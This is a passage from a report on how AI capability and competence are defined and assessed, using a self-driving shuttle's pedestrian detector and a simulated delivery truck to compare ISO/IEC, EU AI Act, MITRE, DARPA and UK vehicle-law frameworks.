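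- If they make a change that doesn't matter, the output should stay the same.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 and the same answer when the user writes "plus" instead of the sign. Suppose instead that the user first tells it to answer 57 to everything. The answer is still correct, but the chatbot isn't adding, because its answer won't change with the numbers. It also isn't adding if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to get 57, because a change of wording could produce a different answer.

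On the test track, the supplier could take the vest off an actor and check that the detector's output stays the same. The supplier could then hang the vest on a post with nobody near it and check that the output changes.

To evaluate a capability, testers ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and measure how often the rest are right. Suppose a chatbot is given 1,000 sums. It adds in 400 cases and gets 392 right. In the other 600 it does something else, such as repeating a number from the question, and is right 30 times by coincidence. It succeeds in 98% of its attempts, so it is probably able to add, but a user who asked all 1,000 questions would get a correct answer only 42% of the time. An assurer has to consider the 42% unless the company can make the chatbot attempt the sum every time.

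Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a capability when the model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions. For example, ten correct answers in ten attempts show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 74%.

They also accept that for some tasks, such as translation, testers can't find a harmless change to the input because almost any change matters. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Telling them apart may require studying the model's internal workings.

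Testing also can't easily rule out a capability, because a model has the capability if it succeeds under even one set of conditions, and testers can try only a few. They can show that a capability exists by finding conditions under which the model succeeds. If they find none, the capability may be what *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls "latent", meaning that prompting or steering could bring it out, or "absent", meaning that the model would need more training to acquire it.

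For a product in use, Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing the conditions that users can't change and testing only inputs the model could receive. A model that has memorised every question it will get then counts as able to answer them in that setting, even though it has no general ability. By that standard, the vest detector could be fine in a warehouse where everybody has to wear a vest, as long as no visitor forgets to wear one.

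### An ability judged against a standard

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, go further and make the setting part of the definition. They define an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from it if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Someone who wants to assess competence therefore has to specify four things:

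- The agent is the set of algorithms, models and data that makes the decisions.
- The context includes the hardware, the surroundings and any constraints on the task.
- The outcomes are the results that matter, such as delivery time.
- The standard is the level that the evaluator requires of those outcomes.

The shuttle's detector misses 1% of people in darkness, so it is competent there if the limit is 2% but not if the limit is 0.5%. In heavy rain it misses 4%, which exceeds both limits. If the town council voted for a stricter limit, the detector could become incompetent without any change to its software.

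This raises the question of whether competence is still something inside the system. A fairground's height limit determines whether a child is tall enough for a ride, but it doesn't affect the child's height. Similarly, the evaluator chooses the 2% threshold, but that choice doesn't affect the detector's tendency to miss 1% of people in darkness.

A system's ability varies with the conditions, so it is closer to a pattern of how well the system would perform in daylight, in darkness, in rain, and in conditions nobody has tried. Some definitions include only this pattern. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines a capability as consistent behaviour across groups of similar test items, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* defines it as measurable behaviour that stays well above a baseline despite small changes in wording.

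These definitions work well for tested conditions. In untested conditions, the cause of the behaviour also matters. A detector that recognises people and one that recognises vests could have the same record on the test track but perform very differently on the street. It makes sense to let the evaluator set the standard and still ask how the system gets its results, because that affects what it will do next.

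### Profiles that predict success

An evaluator can predict a system's results on new tasks by working out its separate abilities from the tasks it passes and fails. Suppose two detectors each miss 40 of the same 1,000 people. One mostly misses people who are far away, and the other mostly misses people behind parked cars. Both detect 96% of the people, but the first will do better on a narrow street full of parked cars and the second on an open road.

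*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) presents a statistical method for finding such differences. Researchers describe what each task demands, then calculate which levels of ability best explain the system's successes and failures. The method works on a single system, whereas many psychological methods need results from a large population.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied a related approach to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated about 16,000 test questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and tested 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For well-known models such as GPT-4o,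 they predicted success or failure on individual questions with about 88% accuracy.

That is useful for choosing a model, but it needs to be compared with a simple baseline. If a model succeeds on 80% of questions, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. A prediction that is wrong for 12% of questions is also far too inaccurate to support the shuttle's 2% limit.

Profiles also depend on failures, and the best models now fail very rarely on many older tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for the missing information in transcripts of what models did on such tests. The researchers got the best results by having a judge compare transcripts in pairs. In some subjects, the models' reasoning and tool use helped to reveal how capable they were, but their messages did not.

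### A truck that estimates its own competence

Israelsen and colleagues want the machine itself to assess whether it can do a job. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts in a town where a motorcycle gang will steal them if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give some information about where the gang is. A supervisor who doesn't know how the software works has to approve or cancel each delivery.

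The software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions under uncertainty. The model has four parts:

- The states are the possible positions of the truck and the gang.
- The actions are to go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- The transition probabilities describe where the truck and the gang are likely to be after each action.
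- The rewards are 1,000 points for reaching the destination, minus 1,000 for being caught, and minus 100 for each time step on the road.

A program called a solver then looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

Israelsen and colleagues split the truck's confidence in itself into five factors.

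| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | A tighter deadline or a detour |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough for this task? | Too little computing time |
| Model quality | Does the model match the real world? | A cruder map of the roads |
| Alignment with user intent | Has the software understood what the supervisor wants? | Unclear instructions |
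| Past experience | How have similar jobs gone? | Failed deliveries on the same roads |

To assess outcomes, the truck simulates the delivery many times and compares each total reward with a minimum that the evaluator has set. Let G be the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting the others as zero. Let L be the average amount by which runs fall short of it, again counting the others as zero. In its simplest form, the score is:

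> outcome score = (G − L) ÷ (G + L)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the truck gets through in 60% of runs, each worth 400 points (1,000 for arriving, less 100 for each of six time steps). In the other 40%, the gang catches it after two steps, for a total of −1,200. If the minimum is zero, G is 240 and L is 480, so the score is about −0.33. The truck usually succeeds, but its losses are much bigger than its gains. If the evaluator lowers the minimum to −500 and changes nothing else, the score rises to about 0.32.

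Systems with the same score can differ in ways that matter for safety. A truck that gains 10 points in 99% of runs and loses 330 in the rest scores 0.5, as does one that loses 10 points in 90% of runs and gains 270 in the rest. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and suggest variants of the formula that weight large deviations more heavily or evaluate several outcomes separately.

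### What the simulations found

In one simulation of 10,000 runs, the truck followed the policy with the best possible average result, but the gang still caught it slightly more often than it reached its destination. Its confidence score was therefore negative. Israelsen and colleagues then tried three road networks with 1,000 runs each, changing nothing else. On the hardest, the truck couldn't reach its destination without being caught. On the next, it had a few chances to escape, but its score was still low. On the easiest, which had several escape routes, its score was much higher.

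The solver quality factor assesses the agent instead, by comparing the truck's solver with a slower, trusted one on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means they do equally well. The solvers in the tests plan by simulating possible futures a limited number of moves ahead. On a map with 13 junctions, solvers that simulated six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which simulated nine. Those that simulated only one to three did much worse.

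On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only the solvers that looked 22 and 28 moves ahead came close to it. A solver that was good enough for the small town was therefore inadequate for the large one. Oddly, the solver that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, higher than any that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers with moderate foresight predicted enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which lowered its score.

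Running the trusted solver on every job would take the truck too long, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks to predict how well the solver would do on a new road network.

A supervisor has to read the two factors together. In one test, the solver had not finished working out its policy, and the outcome score was −1. The score was correct, since the truck would have done badly, but a supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the roads rather than the unfinished policy.

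Israelsen and colleagues fully implement only two of the factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. Model quality could be measured by comparing the truck's logs with its model's predictions, but a truck on its first delivery has no logs. For alignment with user intent, they know of no technique for checking whether the model includes everything the supervisor cares about. Past experience should help the truck learn, perhaps from other trucks, that the gang now saves fuel by waiting in ambush, but how to turn such knowledge into a score is still an open problem.

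There is some evidence that the scores help people. In an online experiment, 255 participants supervised simulated deliveries. Those who saw reports on both factors completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. The experiment used the same kind of simplified delivery problem, so it is weaker evidence about supervisors of real vehicles.

A more basic worry is that the truck assesses its competence using its own model of the world. If the gang buys faster motorcycles and nobody updates the model, the truck will keep reporting high confidence while it gets caught more often. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to people who lack the knowledge they need both to do a job well and to recognize that they are doing it badly. Somebody therefore has to check the self-assessment against actual outcomes.

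### Testing self-assessment for DARPA

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which asked teams to measure four aspects of a system's self-assessment: coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report results from the system that the defence company BAE Systems built.

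The task was to help a simulated self-driving car avoid obstacles. A neural network estimated the distance to each obstacle from a camera image, and any obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre. The team generated 80,000 simulator images showing conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

A second system learned which conditions affected the network. From those conditions it predicted how accurate the network would be and which "strategy" it would use, meaning a group of similar patterns of activity inside the network. If the network uses a strategy in the dark that it normally uses only in sunshine, its estimate may be unreliable. Comparing the predicted strategy with the actual one is a way to look for cases where the network gets the right answer in the wrong way, before an accident reveals them.

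| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | How often performance falls within the predicted range | 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions, 99% with the full detail |
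| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | None reported |

Fidelity uses the Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues describe as the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. A truck that always predicts an 80% chance of success and succeeds in eight out of ten deliveries scores 0.16. A truck that always predicts a 10% chance and succeeds in one out of ten scores 0.09. The second truck gets a better score despite succeeding less often, because its results are easier to predict. A high figure for fidelity therefore doesn't show that the car was good at avoiding obstacles.

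The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the paper is a short report by the company that built the system. Planer and Sierchio don't explain how they turned Brier scores into percentages where higher is better. They measured the network's competence on its training images and don't say which images the reported scores come from. If they scored the second system on images it had learned from, adding detail could raise fidelity from 80% to 99% without improving its predictions for new images.

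Coverage is also much easier to measure in a simulator, where the designers choose the weather and know all the conditions, than on a real road, where nobody has a full list. The missing reliability figure matters most to an operator, who might require, for example, that the network detect 99% of obstacles in time in sunny weather. Accurate warnings help only if the car or its operator can respond with a safer action.

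### Competence as a qualification

In everyday use, a competent person meets the standard for a job. Safety engineering uses the word this way for staff. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires companies to ensure that people have skills and qualifications to match their responsibilities. Sandom (2015) argues in *Competence Considerations for Systems Safety* that safety assurance ultimately depends on the people involved, so any safety claim needs evidence of their competence. He adds that the criteria differ from system to system. A remote operator who is excellent at supervising warehouse carts may not be ready to supervise a shuttle among schoolchildren.

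A qualification is a judgement about ability based on a small sample of performance. A British driving test involves about 40 minutes on the road, and the examiner sees only a few of the situations a driver will meet. This works fairly well because the examiner knows a lot about people in general, including that somebody who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for a child in a blue one. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that our ways of generalising from a performance to a competence don't apply to AI systems. For example, a detector could pass the same 40-minute test and then miss every child in a blue coat.

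Great Britain has nevertheless chosen the human driver as its benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without them. The Department for Transport began work on the principles with a call for evidence in June 2025. At the time, it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

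This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careless drivers cover 10% of all distance and crash five times as often per kilometre as careful ones, a vehicle that only matched the average would crash 40% more often than a careful driver, the law's benchmark. With the German crash statistics used earlier, the collision-free distance needed to show that a car meets the benchmark would rise from 11.6 million km to about 16 million km. In practice the calculation is harder, because crash statistics don't sort drivers into careful and careless.

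British law already uses almost the same phrase to judge human driving. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that test to a particular piece of driving afterwards, so it judges performance. An authority authorising a self-driving vehicle has to decide before the vehicle has carried passengers on most of the roads it will use, and must therefore judge competence. A good record on a test route is sufficient only if the causes of the vehicle's success there will also be present on other roads.

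## One system described under several frameworks

Before the shuttle company opens a new route, it may have to describe the same vehicle to a buyer, a regulator and an insurer who each use a different framework. The table shows how the vehicle is assessed under five frameworks, four of them already discussed. The fifth is from MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), which merges the terms of many existing frameworks into one glossary.

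The shuttle's detector does not change until the supplier retrains it. The shuttle drives itself along a route the company chose, and a remote operator can step in. "Not defined" means that the framework gives an assessor no way to test the shuttle for the property.

| Framework | Accuracy | Adaptability | Autonomy | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 with 22989 | Correct enough in darkness if the requirement is 2% | Probably not adaptive | Not autonomous | Not defined |
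| EU AI Act | Not defined, though high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level | Not adaptive | Has some autonomy | Not defined |
| Ashmore and colleagues | Not defined for a deployed model | Adaptable if engineers can easily replace the detector | Not defined | Not defined |
| Ward and colleagues (MITRE) | Right in 99.57% of pedestrian encounters, with no pass mark | Partly adaptive | Not defined | Not defined |
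| Israelsen and colleagues | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Competent in darkness at a 2% limit, but not in heavy rain |

No framework covers all four properties, and 11 of the 20 cells contain "not defined". An assessor can fill a gap by borrowing a definition from elsewhere. Conflicting verdicts cause more trouble, because the frameworks then use the same word but require different evidence or impose different duties.

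### Where the verdicts conflict

The frameworks differ most on adaptability. For Ashmore and colleagues, evidence of adaptability would be a maintenance record or a timed drill in which engineers replace the detector. Ward and colleagues call a system adaptive if it responds to change, for instance by detecting that its plans have gone wrong or by reaching its aim another way. The shuttle detects when a parked van blocks the road, but it needs the operator's help to get round it. The company would test this by staging an obstruction.

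In ISO/IEC 25059 and the AI Act, adaptability is about a system changing itself, which a fixed detector doesn't do. If the supplier switched on nightly learning, both verdicts would change to "adaptive". Each night's version would need its own evidence, and if the shuttle were classed as high-risk, its maker would also have to control the risk of biased outputs feeding back into training. The other two verdicts on adaptability could stay the same. A town that asks bidders for an "adaptable" shuttle might therefore get one that is easy to service or one that retrains its detector every night.

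The AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 contradict each other on autonomy. The shuttle has some autonomy under the Act because it doesn't work solely under manual control, but it isn't autonomous under the standard because it can't change its own goal or domain. Both documents apply in Europe. The European edition of ISO/IEC 22989 reproduces the international text unchanged, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries have to implement it. A German supplier could truthfully write "not autonomous" on a data sheet and still have to treat the shuttle as an AI system under the Act. An assessor could reach either verdict from the design documents alone. A buyer would need trip records to find out how often the operator has to step in, because neither verdict covers that.

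The frameworks also differ in whether a verdict includes a pass mark. If the town council tightened the limit on misses in darkness from 2% to 0.5%, Israelsen and colleagues' verdict would change at once, ISO/IEC 25059's would change when the new limit became part of the requirements, and MITRE's wouldn't change at all. To show that the detector met the new limit, a test without a miss would have to cover 598 encounters instead of 149. A detector that really misses 1% of people would pass that longer test only about once in 400 attempts.

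### How MITRE built its Landscape

Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents that contained a scheme of assurance terms and were available in early to mid 2023. They chose the ten most comprehensive as their main sources. Their first list of concepts came from two of the ten, NIST's risk management framework and a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues of 36 other frameworks. Ward and colleagues separated ideas that a source had grouped together, such as security and resilience, and merged terms that different sources used for the same idea.

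The team then added concepts from the other eight main sources, wrote definitions and sorted the concepts into categories. AI specialists reviewed the draft, and the team tried it with the kinds of people who would use it. Finally, they compared it with randomly chosen documents from the rest of the collection until it needed no further changes.

The Landscape has 11 categories, such as "Safe" and "Private", and 66 specific needs. Some needs belong to several categories and are counted once in each. "Transparent", for example, appears seven times. There are about 50 distinct needs.

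The glossary has entries for "accurate" and "adaptive", under the category "Effective", but none for autonomy or competence. Ward and colleagues don't explain this, but they can't have overlooked the word "autonomy", since four reports on their reading list have it in the title. None of those four is among the ten main sources, most of which are about ethics, responsible use or risk management.

A likelier reason is that the Landscape lists things that people need from a trustworthy system, and few people need a system to be autonomous for its own sake. The glossary's entry for "Support Human Control" instead requires that people can take over an AI's decisions where necessary. The word "autonomy" appears under "Private", where it means a person's autonomy.

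The glossary includes parts of competence under other names. It defines "effective" as achieving the intended or desired outcomes. Ward and colleagues based their definition of "adaptive" on a 2018 article on human expertise, which may be why it includes noticing when one's understanding is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues want something similar from a machine that assesses its own competence.

The omission is therefore weak evidence about what MITRE considers important, but it can still affect an assessment. MITRE uses the Landscape to help teams discover risks. A team that worked through the glossary for the shuttle would ask whether the operator can take over, but it might not ask how often she has to, or whether good results on the old route will carry over to a new one.

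### How the properties affect one another

A glossary has to list properties separately, but on the shuttle a change in one can weaken the evidence for another.

Adaptability affects accuracy because each update puts earlier test results in doubt. The company's larger test of its 2% claim, with 1,000 encounters in darkness, takes about 67 days, so with monthly updates no version would be in service long enough to complete it.

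The operator's interventions can also hide the detector's errors. Suppose the company doesn't let the shuttle drive itself in heavy rain, and the operator takes over in the dark. A log of misses during self-driving then covers only daylight and shows 8 misses in 8,000 encounters, or 0.1%. The log is correct, but a manager might use it to argue for letting the shuttle drive itself in both conditions. The miss rate would then rise to 0.43%, more than four times the figure in the log. The company can avoid this mistake by leaving the detector running in the background while the operator drives and having reviewers check what it misses.

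Greater autonomy can remove a check on accuracy. Suppose instead that the shuttle drives itself in all conditions while the operator watches every trip, and that she brakes in time for 26 of the 43 people the detector misses in 10,000 encounters. The other 17 misses go uncorrected. If the company stops the constant watching, all 43 go uncorrected, even though the detector is as accurate as before. To get back to 17 uncorrected misses, the supplier would have to cut the miss rate from 0.43% to 0.17%. The company would also lose an easy way to find errors, since each time the operator braked for someone the detector had missed, she marked a recording worth checking.

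### Two detectors with the same miss rate

A system that flags when its output may be wrong can be safer than another with the same error rate. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 43 people in 10,000 encounters. A gives no warning, but B reports low confidence in 30 of the 43 cases, and the shuttle then slows to walking pace.

| In 10,000 encounters | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 43 | 43 |
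| Misses with a warning | 0 | 30 |
| Misses without a warning | 43 | 13 |

If these were test results, the company could claim with 95% confidence that B's rate of misses without a warning is below about 0.21%. For A, the corresponding limit would be about 0.55%.

The benefit depends on what happens after a warning. If slowing down prevents harm in only half of the 30 cases, 28 dangerous misses remain instead of 13. The warnings also cause needless slowdowns. Suppose B warns in 300 encounters, and in 270 of them it has already detected the person, so the shuttle slows for nothing. At a hundred encounters a day, that is nearly three times a day. The real number would be higher, because B can't base a warning on a person it hasn't detected. It has to use some other sign, such as a very dark image, which also occurs on empty streets.

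Functional correctness and MITRE's "accurate" don't distinguish A from B if the only result that counts is whether the detector found the person. Israelsen and colleagues' framework does, because it covers how well a machine estimates its own chances of success. B's warnings could also improve what ISO/IEC calls intervenability, since an operator who gets them in time is more likely to prevent harm.

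B's advantage could disappear in an update. A retrained version might still miss 43 people but give a warning for only ten of them. A test that counted only misses would show no change, so the company has to test the warnings separately.

### The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 remains the one to cite for now, because the second edition is still a draft. ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024), the committee responsible for the standard, changed "Quality model" in the title to "Quality models", and national standards bodies voted on a draft between December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Quality models for AI systems*, still listed the draft in the enquiry phase, with voting closed. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a software-quality website, has since described it as a final draft, which would be the next stage, but the page is only a secondary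 source. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European record of the draft, gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date.

The draft has three main changes:

- It follows the 2023 editions of the general software standards, which brings in safety as a characteristic.
- It adds environmental sustainability.
- It adds a separate model for the quality of AI services, such as the support a supplier gives its customers.

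The definitions of functional correctness, functional adaptability, robustness and intervenability stay the same, so the table's verdicts on the shuttle would not change. The draft's own list of terms still has no entries for autonomy or competence. But the new safety characteristic includes "hazard warning", which seems a natural place to record the difference between detectors A and B.

The draft revision doesn't make "adaptability" any clearer. It keeps both existing senses and adds "service adaptability", for adjusting a service to things like employees' skills. CEN's copy also has some mistakes. For example, the note under the definition of "control" is about social sustainability and was apparently pasted into the wrong entry.

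Guidance on measuring these qualities will probably take longer. The companion standard that supplies the measures, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is also under revision but at an earlier stage.

### One vocabulary or many

Supporters of a single vocabulary can point out that people rarely notice a mistranslation when both sides use the same word. If a supplier writes "adaptable" and a buyer takes it to mean "learns by itself", neither has a reason to ask what the other means. The number of possible misunderstandings also grows quickly as frameworks are added. Fifty frameworks make 1,225 pairs, but translating each framework into a shared vocabulary would take only fifty translations.

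Translating between existing lists is hard even for specialists. Ward and colleagues found that Fjeld and colleagues group safety with security and treat accuracy as a matter of professional responsibility. NIST groups security with resilience, and its nearest heading for accuracy is "Valid & Reliable". Some of the frameworks that Ward and colleagues reviewed define terms circularly. They warn that such confusion can lead organisations to set inconsistent requirements and work at cross-purposes, and cite a 2024 report calling for a common vocabulary to support US-UK cooperation. Their warning is plausible, but they don't give an example of an AI system that failed because people used a term differently.

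The case for sector-specific definitions is that a definition determines what to measure and who has to act, and the right answers differ between sectors. The AI Act needs a low threshold for autonomy, while someone choosing between two shuttles needs a definition that distinguishes them. A single definition for both purposes would probably have to be very general, like "responsive to change", which even a thermostat satisfies. Changing an established term would also make years of records harder to compare. Ward and colleagues accept that an organisation may have good reasons to keep its own terms, such as unusual operating demands, and present the Landscape as a supplement to local frameworks.

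The international AI committee seems to want both general and field-specific terms. ISO's list of its projects includes amendments to the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and a separate part on healthcare terms.

This seems a sensible compromise if the general vocabulary gives each idea its own name and each sector sets its own limits and duties. "Modifiability" could mean the same thing in a hospital and on a bus route, even if a hospital allows a day for an urgent update and a bus company a month. Autonomy will be harder to harmonise, because European law already uses one meaning and a European standard uses a conflicting one. Until one of them changes, a supplier can write "not autonomous as defined in ISO/IEC 22989", which should stop a buyer from assuming that the AI Act doesn't apply.
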